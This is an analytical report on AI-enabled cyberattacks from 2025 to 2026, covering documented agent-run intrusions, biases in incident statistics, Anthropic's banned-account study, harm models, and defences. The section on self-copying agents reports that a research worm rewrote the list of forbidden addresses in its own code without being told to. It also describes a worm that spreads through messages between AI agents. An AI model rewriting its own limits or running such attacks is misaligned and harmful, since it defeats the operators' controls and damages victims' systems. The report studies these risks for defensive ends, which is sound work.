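The table leaves out the steps that attackers took before using AI, because most reports say little about them.

| Case | Human involvement | Novelty of the flaw | Reach | Depth | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, 2026 | Set the goal and interrupted a few times | Fixed four days earlier | At least 440 servers | Domain administrator control at 12 organisations | Low: working files open to anyone |
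| exploit_agent, 2026 | None between a fix and an attack, by design | Already fixed | Unknown | Stolen data, but no proven link to the AI's exploits | Low: server left exposed |
| AI-developed zero-day, 2026 | Criminals planned the attack | Unknown to the maker | No known victims | None known | Untested |
| FortiGate, 2026 | Directed the attack with AI's help | None: weak passwords | Over 600 devices | Control of several Windows networks | Low: working files open to anyone |
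| Espionage, 2025 | Four to six main decisions per campaign | Mostly familiar methods | About 30 targets, few entered | Data theft in some cases | Anthropic noticed it through its own service |
| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | Varied | Mostly simple or overlooked weaknesses | At least 162 ConnectWise customers; at least nine Vapor Panda victims | Privileged access, sometimes within three hours | Low: noisy traffic |

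None of these reports ties a confirmed break-in to a flaw that AI had discovered. The attackers with many known victims used weak passwords, login details they had already obtained, or flaws with published fixes. The one zero-day in the table has no known victims.

Attacks also rarely combine wide reach with deep access. The PaperCut agents entered 440 servers but took over only 12 organisations, and the FortiGate attacker took over only some of the networks behind 600 devices. NotPetya had combined the two, but only to destroy. For most of the PaperCut servers, the files do not show whether the agents were unable to go deeper or the attacker was not interested.

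The table covers different attackers with different aims, so its column on human involvement does not show a steady move toward autonomy between 2025 and late 2026. The FortiGate attacker did more of the directing in early 2026 than the spies reportedly did the year before. The table lists exploit_agent as the most autonomous partly because Google described what its code was designed to do, whereas the other rows describe what people did during an attack.

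### How mistakes decide which cases come to light

The well-documented PaperCut campaign is enough to prove that an attacker with a cheap model and public tools can enter hundreds of organisations in two days and gain full control of some within minutes. Documented cases cannot show how common such attacks are, however many are collected, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or were mistaken for ordinary ones.

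Attackers' mistakes largely determine which cases investigators can study. Blackpoint used an open directory to learn how the PaperCut attacker worked. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Amazon could read the FortiGate attacker's files because they were publicly accessible. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Hunt.io found three open directories on a server in Hong Kong, where an agent was exploring the network of Thailand's finance ministry by itself. SOCRadar, another security company, says it could see 8,436 exposed files on an attacker's server in Moscow because of "an operational mistake", and it warns against assuming that this attacker is usually so careless.

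Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use agents, and investigators find only those who leave a server exposed. If one in five careless attackers does this, but only one in a hundred careful ones, investigators will find 20 careless attackers and one careful one. They might conclude that about 95% of attackers with agents are careless, when the true share is half. They would also miss 179 of the 200 attackers.

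Stealth is low in the table partly because of how the cases came to light. Agents may well be noisy, as Google and the FBI both report, but quiet ones would seldom appear in such a list. Careful attackers may also choose their victims better and get further into each network, in which case the known cases understate the damage agents do. Or skilled attackers may rarely use agents yet because agents make noise. The published cases are consistent with either possibility.

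Exposed files create a second bias, because AI use is easier to recognise when investigators can read the attacker's files. An investigator who sees only the victim's side may find a new account and some stolen passwords, which could also be the work of a person. Blackpoint started by investigating an attack on a PaperCut server, and learned from the attacker's notes how much AI had done. If the attacker's directory had not been exposed, Blackpoint might have reported the attack as ordinary exploitation of a new flaw.

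Victims' records may become more useful for detecting AI agents. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they worked. Google has also found signs in the traffic and code of agent programs, but it expects these programs to become stealthier, so a method that detects 2026 agents may miss later ones.

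Agents' own records need checking as well. The espionage agents reported login details that did not work, and one of the PaperCut tools counted a connection as successful before it had opened. Amazon was cautious about the ARTEX records from its decoys for the same reason. A list of victims from an attacker's files is reliable only if someone contacts those organisations or finds separate evidence, such as passwords that really belong to them.

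Reports of agent-run attacks could increase even if the attacks do not, because companies such as Hunt.io now search for directories that attackers have left open, and a report about AI attracts more attention than one about a familiar script. A company that responds to break-ins could better estimate how common these attacks are by taking all its cases from a given month, however they were discovered, and checking each for the same traces of agents. The sample would then no longer depend on attackers' mistakes, although the company's clients would not represent every victim.

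## Incident statistics and AI companies' records of misuse

Companies that respond to break-ins publish yearly statistics on their cases, including those where the attacker left no files exposed. These statistics measure how common something was among one company's cases. How far they apply to attacks in general depends on how cases enter the collection.

### Who keeps the records

Organisations hire incident responders to investigate and end intrusions. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents from 2025, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation that year. Both leave out victims who never noticed the intrusion, dealt with it themselves or could not afford help, so a small hotel with a hacked booking system would probably appear in neither.

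Insurers learn of incidents through claims, so they know the costs well, but only for policyholders whose losses were large enough to claim. AI companies can read what someone asked a model to do, sometimes before any attack, but they often don't know what happened to the victim. They also see only activity on their own services, so Anthropic's records would not include an attack like the PaperCut campaign, whose agents ran on a DeepSeek model.

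The American telecoms company Verizon combines many such collections in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, helped it assemble records of more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon calls an incident a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person.

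Ransomware was present in 48% of these breaches. That figure covers only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and had it reported. In an appendix to the report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns that it does not mean a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The data leave out failed attacks, so they cannot be used to tell whether AI has made an attempt more likely to succeed.

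### How attackers got in

Verizon and Mandiant both record the first step of each intrusion. Mandiant's percentages cover only the investigations in which it could identify that step.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31%, up from 20% | 32%, the most common for the sixth year |
| Stolen login details | 13%, down from 22% | 9%, down from 16% |
| Phishing messages | 16%, unchanged | 6% for email, down from 14% |
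| Deception in a live conversation | 6%, newly tracked as a way in | 11% for phone calls, now the second most common |

Exploited flaws were the most common starting point for breaches in Verizon's data for the first time in the report's 19 years. Part of the rise may come from a change in collection, because Verizon gathered far more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns than before. For example, if the older sources supplied 10,000 breaches, 20% of which began with an exploited flaw, and the new collection added 4,000 breaches from campaigns like the MOVEit thefts, 60% of which began that way, the combined share would be 31% even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The real effect may be much smaller, but Verizon's margin of error of less than one percentage point does not cover it, because that margin reflects only chance.

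A third of the fall in the share of breaches that began with stolen login details is also due to Verizon's decision to count live deception separately. Under the old categories, the share would have been 16% instead of 13%. Attackers also use stolen login details after they get in. Across all stages of an attack, Verizon found that attackers used them in 39% of breaches, more than any other method it compared.

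The share of intrusions that Mandiant attributes to each entry method depends heavily on which cases it handles. Exploits were the way in for 51% of its investigations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In Asia and the Pacific, their share fell from 64% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that exploits accounted for 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases, where phone calls were the most common way in, at 23%. A few more cloud cases would therefore lower the overall share of exploits even if criminals worked the same way as before.

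Slower patching could also explain some of the rise in exploited flaws, because attackers using the same scripts as before would have found more vulnerable machines. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list that were detected on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11, and the median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43.

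Many of those scripts use old flaws. Verizon found almost daily attempts to exploit nearly half of the listed flaws that had recent activity. Of the flaws attacked this often, 80% had entered the CVE catalogue before 2024, which fits the continuity model.

Attacks can also become much faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to other groups, which may install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In many cases the first group now installs the second group's software automatically instead of advertising the access on a forum. Someone who saw only these two figures might well have attributed the change to AI agents.

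### Whether AI caused the breaches

Mandiant's investigators traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and concluded that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". They did find attackers using AI, however. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals login details. The program checked victims' computers for AI tools and used prepared prompts to make those tools search for configuration files.

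Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year. That was 56% more than in IBM's previous report, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. This does not necessarily contradict Mandiant's judgement, because IBM counted the use of AI, while Mandiant judged whether AI was the cause. If a thief asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a phishing email that would have fooled the victim anyway, the thief has used AI without it causing the breach.

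To establish cause, an investigator would have to know what the attacker would have done without AI, which the victim's records rarely show. In describing its methods, Verizon calls its data a convenience sample that can show correlation at best, and it leaves proof of causes to randomised trials.

Mandiant's judgement also covers a period that ended before the most capable agents appeared. Its cases run to December 2025 and Verizon's to October 2025, so neither collection includes the 2026 attacks that used ARTEX or hundreds of agents. Google announced in November 2026 that agent-run attacks had crossed a "significant threshold", but this concerns 2026 and does not contradict Mandiant's judgement on 2025. The announcement is also based on individual cases and does not estimate what share of all breaches were agent-run.

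Publicity about these reports often overstates the data. According to the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of breaches, but that figure includes every breach that began with an exploited flaw, with or without AI. Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), made this mistake easier by presenting the 31% as a finding about "an AI world" and describing AI as fundamentally reshaping the industry. A note about the cover of the full report instead calls for "Refinement, not revolution".

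CrowdStrike's count of 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 is harder to interpret because it groups attacks by who carried them out. Suppose 100 criminal groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and analysts know that nine of them use AI in the first year and 17 in the second. Attacks by AI-enabled groups rise from 90 to 170, or by 89%, even though no group attacks more often, and AI may have played no part in most of the 170. To rule this out, CrowdStrike would have to follow the same groups through both years and compare them with groups that don't use AI. The percentage also doesn't show the scale of the increase, since a rise from nine attacks to 17 would also be 89%.

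CrowdStrike, Verizon, IBM and Mandiant all sell security services, so they benefit when customers believe that the threat is growing quickly. This is a reason to check what each company counted, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. It also makes Mandiant's judgement somewhat more credible, because Mandiant had little commercial reason to play down AI.

### A year of banned accounts

Anthropic has the most detailed published record of what attackers ask an AI model to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are only some of those banned. The analysis had four steps:

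1. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts.
2. The researchers produced a summary of each account's activity.
3. They matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques grouped by purpose, such as getting in or stealing data. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.
4. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

Guru and colleagues assign up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute and how easily the attacker could automate its use, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. They add these parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a high score. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

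Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% had it write malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Nearly all of the increase was a shift from low to medium risk. Anthropic shared 793 of the accounts, covering 11 of the 12 months, with Verizon, which reports that fewer than 1% of them (at most seven accounts) were high or critical risk.

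A modest change in scores could produce such a jump, because many accounts may have scores near the cutoff between low and medium. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would be enough.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Improved models could also have raised the scores, because the same request may score higher if the model can do more with it. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would not mean that the attackers had changed.

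The kinds of help attackers sought from Claude changed only slightly. Its use to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues see a "subtle directional shift" towards work inside networks, but they also found that the overall pattern stayed stable throughout the year, with far more help early in an attack than late. This is weak evidence of hands-on intrusion at scale.

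### What the techniques reveal

Among the banned accounts, the number of techniques used explained only about 7% of the variation in risk score (a correlation of 0.27), although security analysts have often treated attackers who use many techniques as more dangerous. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the spies stood out because they had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages by itself.

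The data support the claim that the number of techniques is a poor guide to Anthropic's risk score. They do not show that it was a good guide before AI, because the study has no comparable group of attackers from that period. Anthropic also devised the risk score itself, and nobody has published a comparison between the scores and the damage the accounts later did.

Verizon used its 793 accounts to check whether AI was introducing unusual methods, and found that attackers were mostly getting help with things existing software could already do. For each technique an attacker sought help with, it counted the known malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique used by at most one known program.

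This method would miss the kind of novelty that Guru and colleagues consider most dangerous. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for an agent that links familiar steps and decides what to do next, so an attack run that way would count as a collection of ordinary techniques.

The accounts also provide a rough test of whether AI is causing the changes in how attackers gain access. Of the AI help with gaining access, 44% was for phishing and 32% for exploiting flaws. If this help were driving the trends in breaches, phishing should have grown at least as much as exploitation. In Verizon's data, phishing stayed at 16% while exploitation of flaws rose by 11 percentage points.

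Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without making their emails more successful against organisations. But AI may have been more useful for exploits than for phishing, which would make the number of requests misleading. Verizon's data also exclude fraud against private individuals, and the two collections overlap by only eight months. A constant share can also hide growth, since phishing would still account for 16% of breaches if every kind of breach doubled.

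### New attackers or stronger ones

If AI is widening the pool of attackers, people without the necessary skill should be carrying out serious intrusions. Anthropic thinks this has begun. Its *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It adds that less sophisticated attackers can now have AI do the work inside a network that once required technical knowledge.

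The small gap between 16 and 20 could arise because AI made up for missing skill, or because skilled attackers already knew how to do much of the work and so asked for less help. The study counts only the techniques for which people used Claude, and an expert may use many others without it.

The measure of skill has a similar weakness because Claude graded each person from their prompts and use of tools. Claude may overrate a beginner who copies an expert's prompts or underrate an expert who writes short, careless requests.

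Asking for help with an intrusion is different from completing one. Guru and colleagues found more low- and mid-skilled people using Claude for live operations in the second half of the year, but they do not report how many got into a network or did damage there. In the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices with a chatbot seldom finished the harder attacks. However, about 80% of the banned accounts used Claude Code, and in the later test by Sperisen and colleagues, that agent completed the same challenges from prompts that showed almost no expertise. It is therefore plausible that some of the less skilled users completed intrusions they would once have failed to complete.

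The same records fit the view that AI mainly strengthens existing attackers. A criminal who has written malware for years and now has Claude write it would be counted in the 67%, and the records of banned accounts include no history that would distinguish this person from a newcomer. Anthropic could learn more by tracing accounts to confirmed victims and checking with police whether the account owners had hacked anyone before they had access to AI. If many of the owners behind serious intrusions had never done so, that would be much better evidence of a wider pool of attackers than the number of techniques they used.

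## Quantitative models of the added risk

Incident records rarely show what attackers would have done without AI, so some researchers estimate it with a model. A risk model turns a threat model into an amount of money by multiplying four numbers:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Researchers calculate this once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

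Suppose 50 gangs each attack 100 small companies a year. They succeed 2% of the time and each success costs the victim $200,000, so the gangs cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, harm triples (2 × 1.5) to $60 million a year. The extra attempts alone would have added $20 million and the higher success rate alone $10 million. The remaining $10 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

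### Nine attacks, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, applies this formula to nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur diverts a company's invoice payments. In others, small groups steal data or sell access to networks, larger gangs flood websites with traffic or use ransomware against small or large companies, and more capable attackers sabotage small or large infrastructure sites. In the last, a state carries out espionage. The model counts only economic harm.

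To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI divides it into steps from MITRE's catalogue and assumes that every step must succeed. It then multiplies the steps' probabilities, each estimated given that the previous step succeeded. A ransomware attack on a small company has nine steps that can fail. Each has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance that all nine succeed is only 6.4%. AI helps attackers most at the weakest steps, because raising a 50% step to 100% doubles the overall chance, while raising a 90% step to 100% increases it by only about a ninth.

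The estimates without AI come from police, government and industry data, and an expert reviewed each scenario. For ransomware against small companies, SaferAI assumes ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The estimated annual harm is about $104 million, though SaferAI rounds down the loss per attack and gets $102 million.

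To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking-contest puzzles) and BountyBench (real flaws for which companies had paid rewards). Estimators judged how each number in the formula would change if AI could solve a given task. Nine human experts did this for ransomware against small companies, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the roles of five experts. It also ran these simulated experts on the small-company scenario as a check.

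The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for that scenario. The last three rows are calculated from these values, with the four steps that nobody re-estimated left unchanged.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
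| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual harm | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

With the AI of late 2025, harm is about 2.4 times the baseline, although no single factor changes dramatically. The higher chance of success accounts for a little over half of the increase, more gangs and attempts for about 30%, and larger losses for the rest. Because the factors multiply, these shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale so that they add up to 100%.

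These single values are very uncertain. SaferAI also ran 100,000 simulations that drew each number from its estimated range. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the results lay between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. The most common result was $103 million. It is below the table's figure because the simulated ranges for the weakest steps extend much further down than up, so its closeness to the $104 million baseline does not mean that AI added nothing. With AI that solves the hardest tasks, the most common result was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

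The ratio between the columns is probably less uncertain than the amounts. If there are 30 gangs instead of ten, both the baseline harm and the harm with AI triple. But the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The other eight scenarios may therefore understate the added harm too.

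### Three kinds of uplift

SaferAI defines efficacy uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift as the total number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it. In the table, late-2025 AI gives an efficacy uplift of about 1.6 and a volume uplift of about 1.3. Target uplift, which has no formula, means that attackers can move on to larger or better-defended victims. SaferAI found no clear sign of it in ransomware, where more gangs attacked small companies but hardly more attacked large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed.

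The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would also draw more police attention and require more infrastructure.

Expected harm fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. In the espionage scenario, the volume of attacks also fell (volume uplift below 1). The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled spies or slow them down. Multiplying the factors turned a small reduction in each into a large reduction in expected harm.

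Part of this fall comes from the method. SaferAI describes an uncertain quantity by its lowest, most likely and highest values, and calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

SaferAI found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges when predicting AI's effect, which can lower the average even when an expert expects more attacks. Suppose a spy agency makes between 5 and 100 attempts a year, most likely 10, with an average of about 24. A simulated expert predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to 5 to 25, so the average falls to 13. This fall is poor evidence that AI makes spies less active, especially since Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored group using AI agents against about 30 organisations.

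### An estimate for the whole world

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the total harm that public access to Claude Mythos Preview could add. They start from $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage without AI, an outside estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among five tiers of attacker, choosing numbers that add up to $500 billion.

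| Attacker tier and typical attacks | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: stolen accounts and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2: business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3: ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4: zero-day attacks and attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
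| 5: attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For account theft, for example, the model assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. It assumes that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of those succeed, which adds $19.2 billion in annual losses.

Anterola and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and most are their own judgements. Several assumptions push the total in a known direction:

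- Defenders gain nothing from AI. This makes the estimate too high, particularly in the lowest two tiers, where the researchers think defensive AI is most mature. If it prevented half of the added harm there, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.
- Added attempts are a fixed fraction of the attempts made without AI. This makes the estimate too low if one person with agents can launch as many attacks as thousands of people did before.
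- Only the added attempts succeed more often. This also makes the estimate too low, because existing criminals can use AI too. If all attempts in the lowest three tiers succeeded at the rate assumed for the added ones, AI would add about $164 billion there, instead of $67.7 billion.
- Added attacks on large companies succeed 60% of the time, the rate at which Mythos Preview took over a weakly defended test network. This probably makes the estimate too high for companies with working defences. Multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives only 8.4%, and the researchers leave this sevenfold difference unresolved.

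The estimate depends only partly on the last assumption. It would still be $49.9 billion if the model had never taken over the test network, and $79.9 billion if it had succeeded every time. Most of the added harm comes from the assumed increase in ordinary fraud and malware, which hacking tests don't measure.

### Why averages fail for rare disasters

Multiplying averages works reasonably well for crimes that happen thousands of times a year, but badly for a simultaneous attack on shared systems. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers to an attack in a given year, so that ten lose them in an average year. If the attacks are unrelated, the number will rarely exceed 20, and other hospitals can take the patients. Now suppose that all 1,000 depend on one supplier, and that there is a 1% chance each year that someone disables it. The average is still ten a year,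 but in 99 years out of 100 no hospital is affected, and in the remaining year all of them are.

A change in the risk of a rare disaster is also hard to detect from past data. If the yearly chance is 1%, the probability of a decade without a disaster is about 90%. If AI doubles the yearly chance to 2%, that probability is still about 82%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that its experts gave ranges around an average, and that people find it hard to include very rare, very large losses in such a range. SaferAI suggests modelling extreme losses separately and telling decision-makers how likely harm is to exceed a given amount.

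Anterola and colleagues do include very large events, but their numbers are hard to believe. They assume that, without AI, there would be 12 attempts a year at a "strategic national-scale compromise", each with a 10% chance of success, and that each success would cost $10 billion. That implies more than one such compromise a year on average. Of the attacks between 2001 and 2023 described earlier, only NotPetya has a damage estimate that high.

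In the model, AI then adds 2% more of these attempts, and one in 1,000 of the added attempts succeeds. Under these assumptions, AI would cause one extra disaster in about 4,200 years, or $2.4 million in average annual harm. If AI instead raised existing state attackers' success rate from 10% to 12%, it would cause an extra disaster about every four years, or $2.4 billion in average annual harm. Because a small change in one guess multiplies the result by 1,000, the table's near-zero figure for tier 5 doesn't justify dismissing this threat model.

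### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws and safety policies can require action without an estimate of how likely a disaster is. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The $67.9 billion estimate is a total for a year of mostly small crimes, so it can't be compared directly with the law's $1 billion threshold.

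AI companies set their own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues found that these measure different things. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 refers to added harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's policy of April 2025 describes what a model can do. Its "High" level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI later assigned both Astra models to the next level up, "Critical". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for hacking, although an earlier version had listed it as a possible serious risk.

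A capability threshold is easier to test than a harm threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model with a fixed budget and harness completes a single full takeover of The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's network. They argue that going from no successes to some matters regardless of the estimated harm in dollars.

Harm also depends on who can access the AI. In one model, Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year in harm if anyone could download it, more than 400 times the $0.3 billion it would add if only vetted customers could use it. These figures rest on guesses about the effect of each kind of access, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, a "Critical" AI model with tight access could plausibly cause less harm than a weaker one that anyone can modify.

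### Agents that copy themselves

A self-spreading agent could attack many targets at once without a large team. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The researchers had given the machines common, known weaknesses.

The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. When it took over a machine with such a processor, it installed the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their prompts to that machine. The worm therefore did not depend on an AI company's service, which could be shut off, and the attacker paid nothing for additional computing.

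In 15 week-long runs, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, mostly because the worm got details of the attack code wrong. Many copies working in parallel made up for these failures. The worm also found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being told to, which suggests that built-in rules may not reliably limit such a program.

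This worm spread far more slowly than its predecessors. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of about 38 hours, though it probably spread faster at first. Mirai doubled every 75 minutes and Slammer every 8.5 seconds. But the agent can attack more kinds of machine, and patching one flaw would close only one of its routes.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can spread between different kinds of machines, but weaker evidence that it could spread between well-run organisations. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching would still interrupt its spread.

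*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, a worm that spreads through messages between AI agents that people already use. The worm succeeded in 63% of attacks on a test system. Such a worm could reach many organisations at once if they all ran similar agents, but it cannot infect a computer that runs no AI agents.

Self-spreading agents also violate an assumption of the harm formula. If each copy makes its own attempts, the number of attempts no longer depends on how many attackers there are or how hard they work. One careless release could then lead to more attempts than all the gangs in SaferAI's scenario make combined.

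### What the events of 2026 would change

The PaperCut campaign suggests that SaferAI's model underestimates how many attacks a gang attempts and overestimates how often it succeeds after entry. The model assumes 215 attempts per gang per year with the AI of late 2025, and the high end of its range for much better AI is 712. The PaperCut attacker entered at least 440 servers in about two days. The model also assumes that a gang that can run code on a machine has a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, even without AI. The PaperCut agents gained domain administrator control in only 2.7% of cases, partly because the attacker left many victims alone.

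If the remaining steps of a ransomware attack had succeeded at the model's rates without AI, the 12 takeovers would have led to about four completed attacks in two days. In SaferAI's model, a typical gang without AI completes about 13 a year. But one exceptional campaign can't replace an average, so to revise the model, researchers would need to know how many attempts ordinary gangs now make, including those that fail.

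Better AI also changes which column of SaferAI's table to use. The best AI in SaferAI's model solved 55% of Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93%. The last column is now the closer match for inputs that depend on Cybench, including moving between machines and the loss per attack, though these two differ little between the two AI columns. The number of gangs and attempts depends instead on BountyBench, where published scores were still low.

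By contrast, the AI Security Institute's later results on harder networks would barely change the worldwide estimate. That estimate depends much more on how many fraud and malware attempts AI adds, so data from email providers and banks could improve it more than another hacking test could.

Records of actual losses would be the best check on both models. If harm from ransomware against small companies has more than doubled, insurance claims and ransom payments for 2026 should show it. Ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide an increase of $67.9 billion on a baseline of $500 billion, which is only 14%. In surveys by the security company Sophos that SaferAI cites, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in the next.

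## Which defences the evidence supports

Insurance claims are also some of the best evidence on defences, because insurers often know what protection each customer had. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched claims with questionnaires in which organisations answered hundreds of questions about their security. It found that automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to servers and operating systems, had by far the largest effect. Organisations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident.

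But organisations don't adopt such measures at random. One that automates its settings probably also has more security staff and newer machines, so the measured effect of hardening includes the effects of those too. The ranking also changed in a later edition. TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025) lists the top four as detection software, logging, staff training and planning for incidents, with no mention of hardening. These studies are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary measures work than that any one of them works best.

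### Removing systems from the open internet

Taking systems off the open internet helps against ordinary scripts, fast exploits for patched flaws and zero-days, because attackers cannot scan or exploit a server they cannot reach. This protection works even if nobody knows which flaw attackers will use next. Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no stolen password and no mistake by a user, up from 53% a year earlier. An attacker who can reach a machine with such a flaw often needs nothing else to compromise it.

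Many companies put their internal network behind a VPN, which staff use to connect from outside. But a company that runs its own VPN device has to leave that device open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026) reports that attackers entered through remote access services in 87% of the insurer At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and through VPNs in 73% of the cases with a known way in. In At-Bay's data for 2024, businesses that ran their own VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. That is a large gap for a single piece of equipment, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

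Small businesses have a strong reason to replace such devices. Among At-Bay's customers with revenue under $25 million, ransomware became 21% more frequent in 2025 and the average loss rose by 40% to $422,000. Gangs attacked vulnerable devices whatever the size of the company.

Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* reports that Censys found AI-related software at 267,915 internet addresses in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. The most common program was n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the passwords for those services. Of the n8n servers that reported their version, 76% were running one with a critical flaw.

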